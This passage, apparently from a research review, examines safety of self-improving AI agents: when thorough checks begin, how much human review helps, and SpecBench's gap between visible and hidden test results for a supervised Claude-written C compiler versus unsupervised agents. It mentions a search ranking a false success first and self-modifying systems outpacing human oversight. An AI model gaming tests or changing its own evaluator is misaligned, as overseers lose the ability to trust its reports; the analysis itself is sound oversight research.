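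Starting thorough checks later was less reliable. In tasks about user consent, where full testing began in the fourth round, 33.3% of the searches ended with a safe program when the model kept editing the current version, compared with 90.3% when it edited the original each time. A review at a fixed point can therefore come too late if the next edits start from code that is already faulty.

These results depend on having a correct original and a complete set of rules to test against. A company that improves a general-purpose agent may have neither. Going back to the agent's first version could also restore old faults along with old safeguards.

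### Does human review help?

None of these studies runs the same search with and without a person approving the changes, so the benefit of human review is largely unmeasured. The DGM case shows that people can recognise a false success that a search ranks first, but it doesn't show how many others they would miss. Zhang and colleagues released the full logs of their hyperagents for others to audit, but they warn that such systems could change faster than people can follow.

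*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, finds limited evidence on safety when a system inherits changes to its own improvement procedure. It recommends keeping the safety requirements and the evaluator outside that procedure's control, but this is a design principle, not a tested result.

SpecBench comes closest to comparing supervised and unsupervised agents. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, by their account under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working alone on the same task was 55 points.

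This is one project, and the comparison favours the compiler because its developers had tested it against a public collection of more than 900 programs, which is the source of 150 of SpecBench's 299 hidden tests. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the others, which would make the gap about 31 points. The project also used several Claude agents in parallel, so it isn't clear how closely a person followed individual changes.

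In nearly all of its failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The public collection contains only valid programs, so neither the tests nor the people relying on them had detected the fault.
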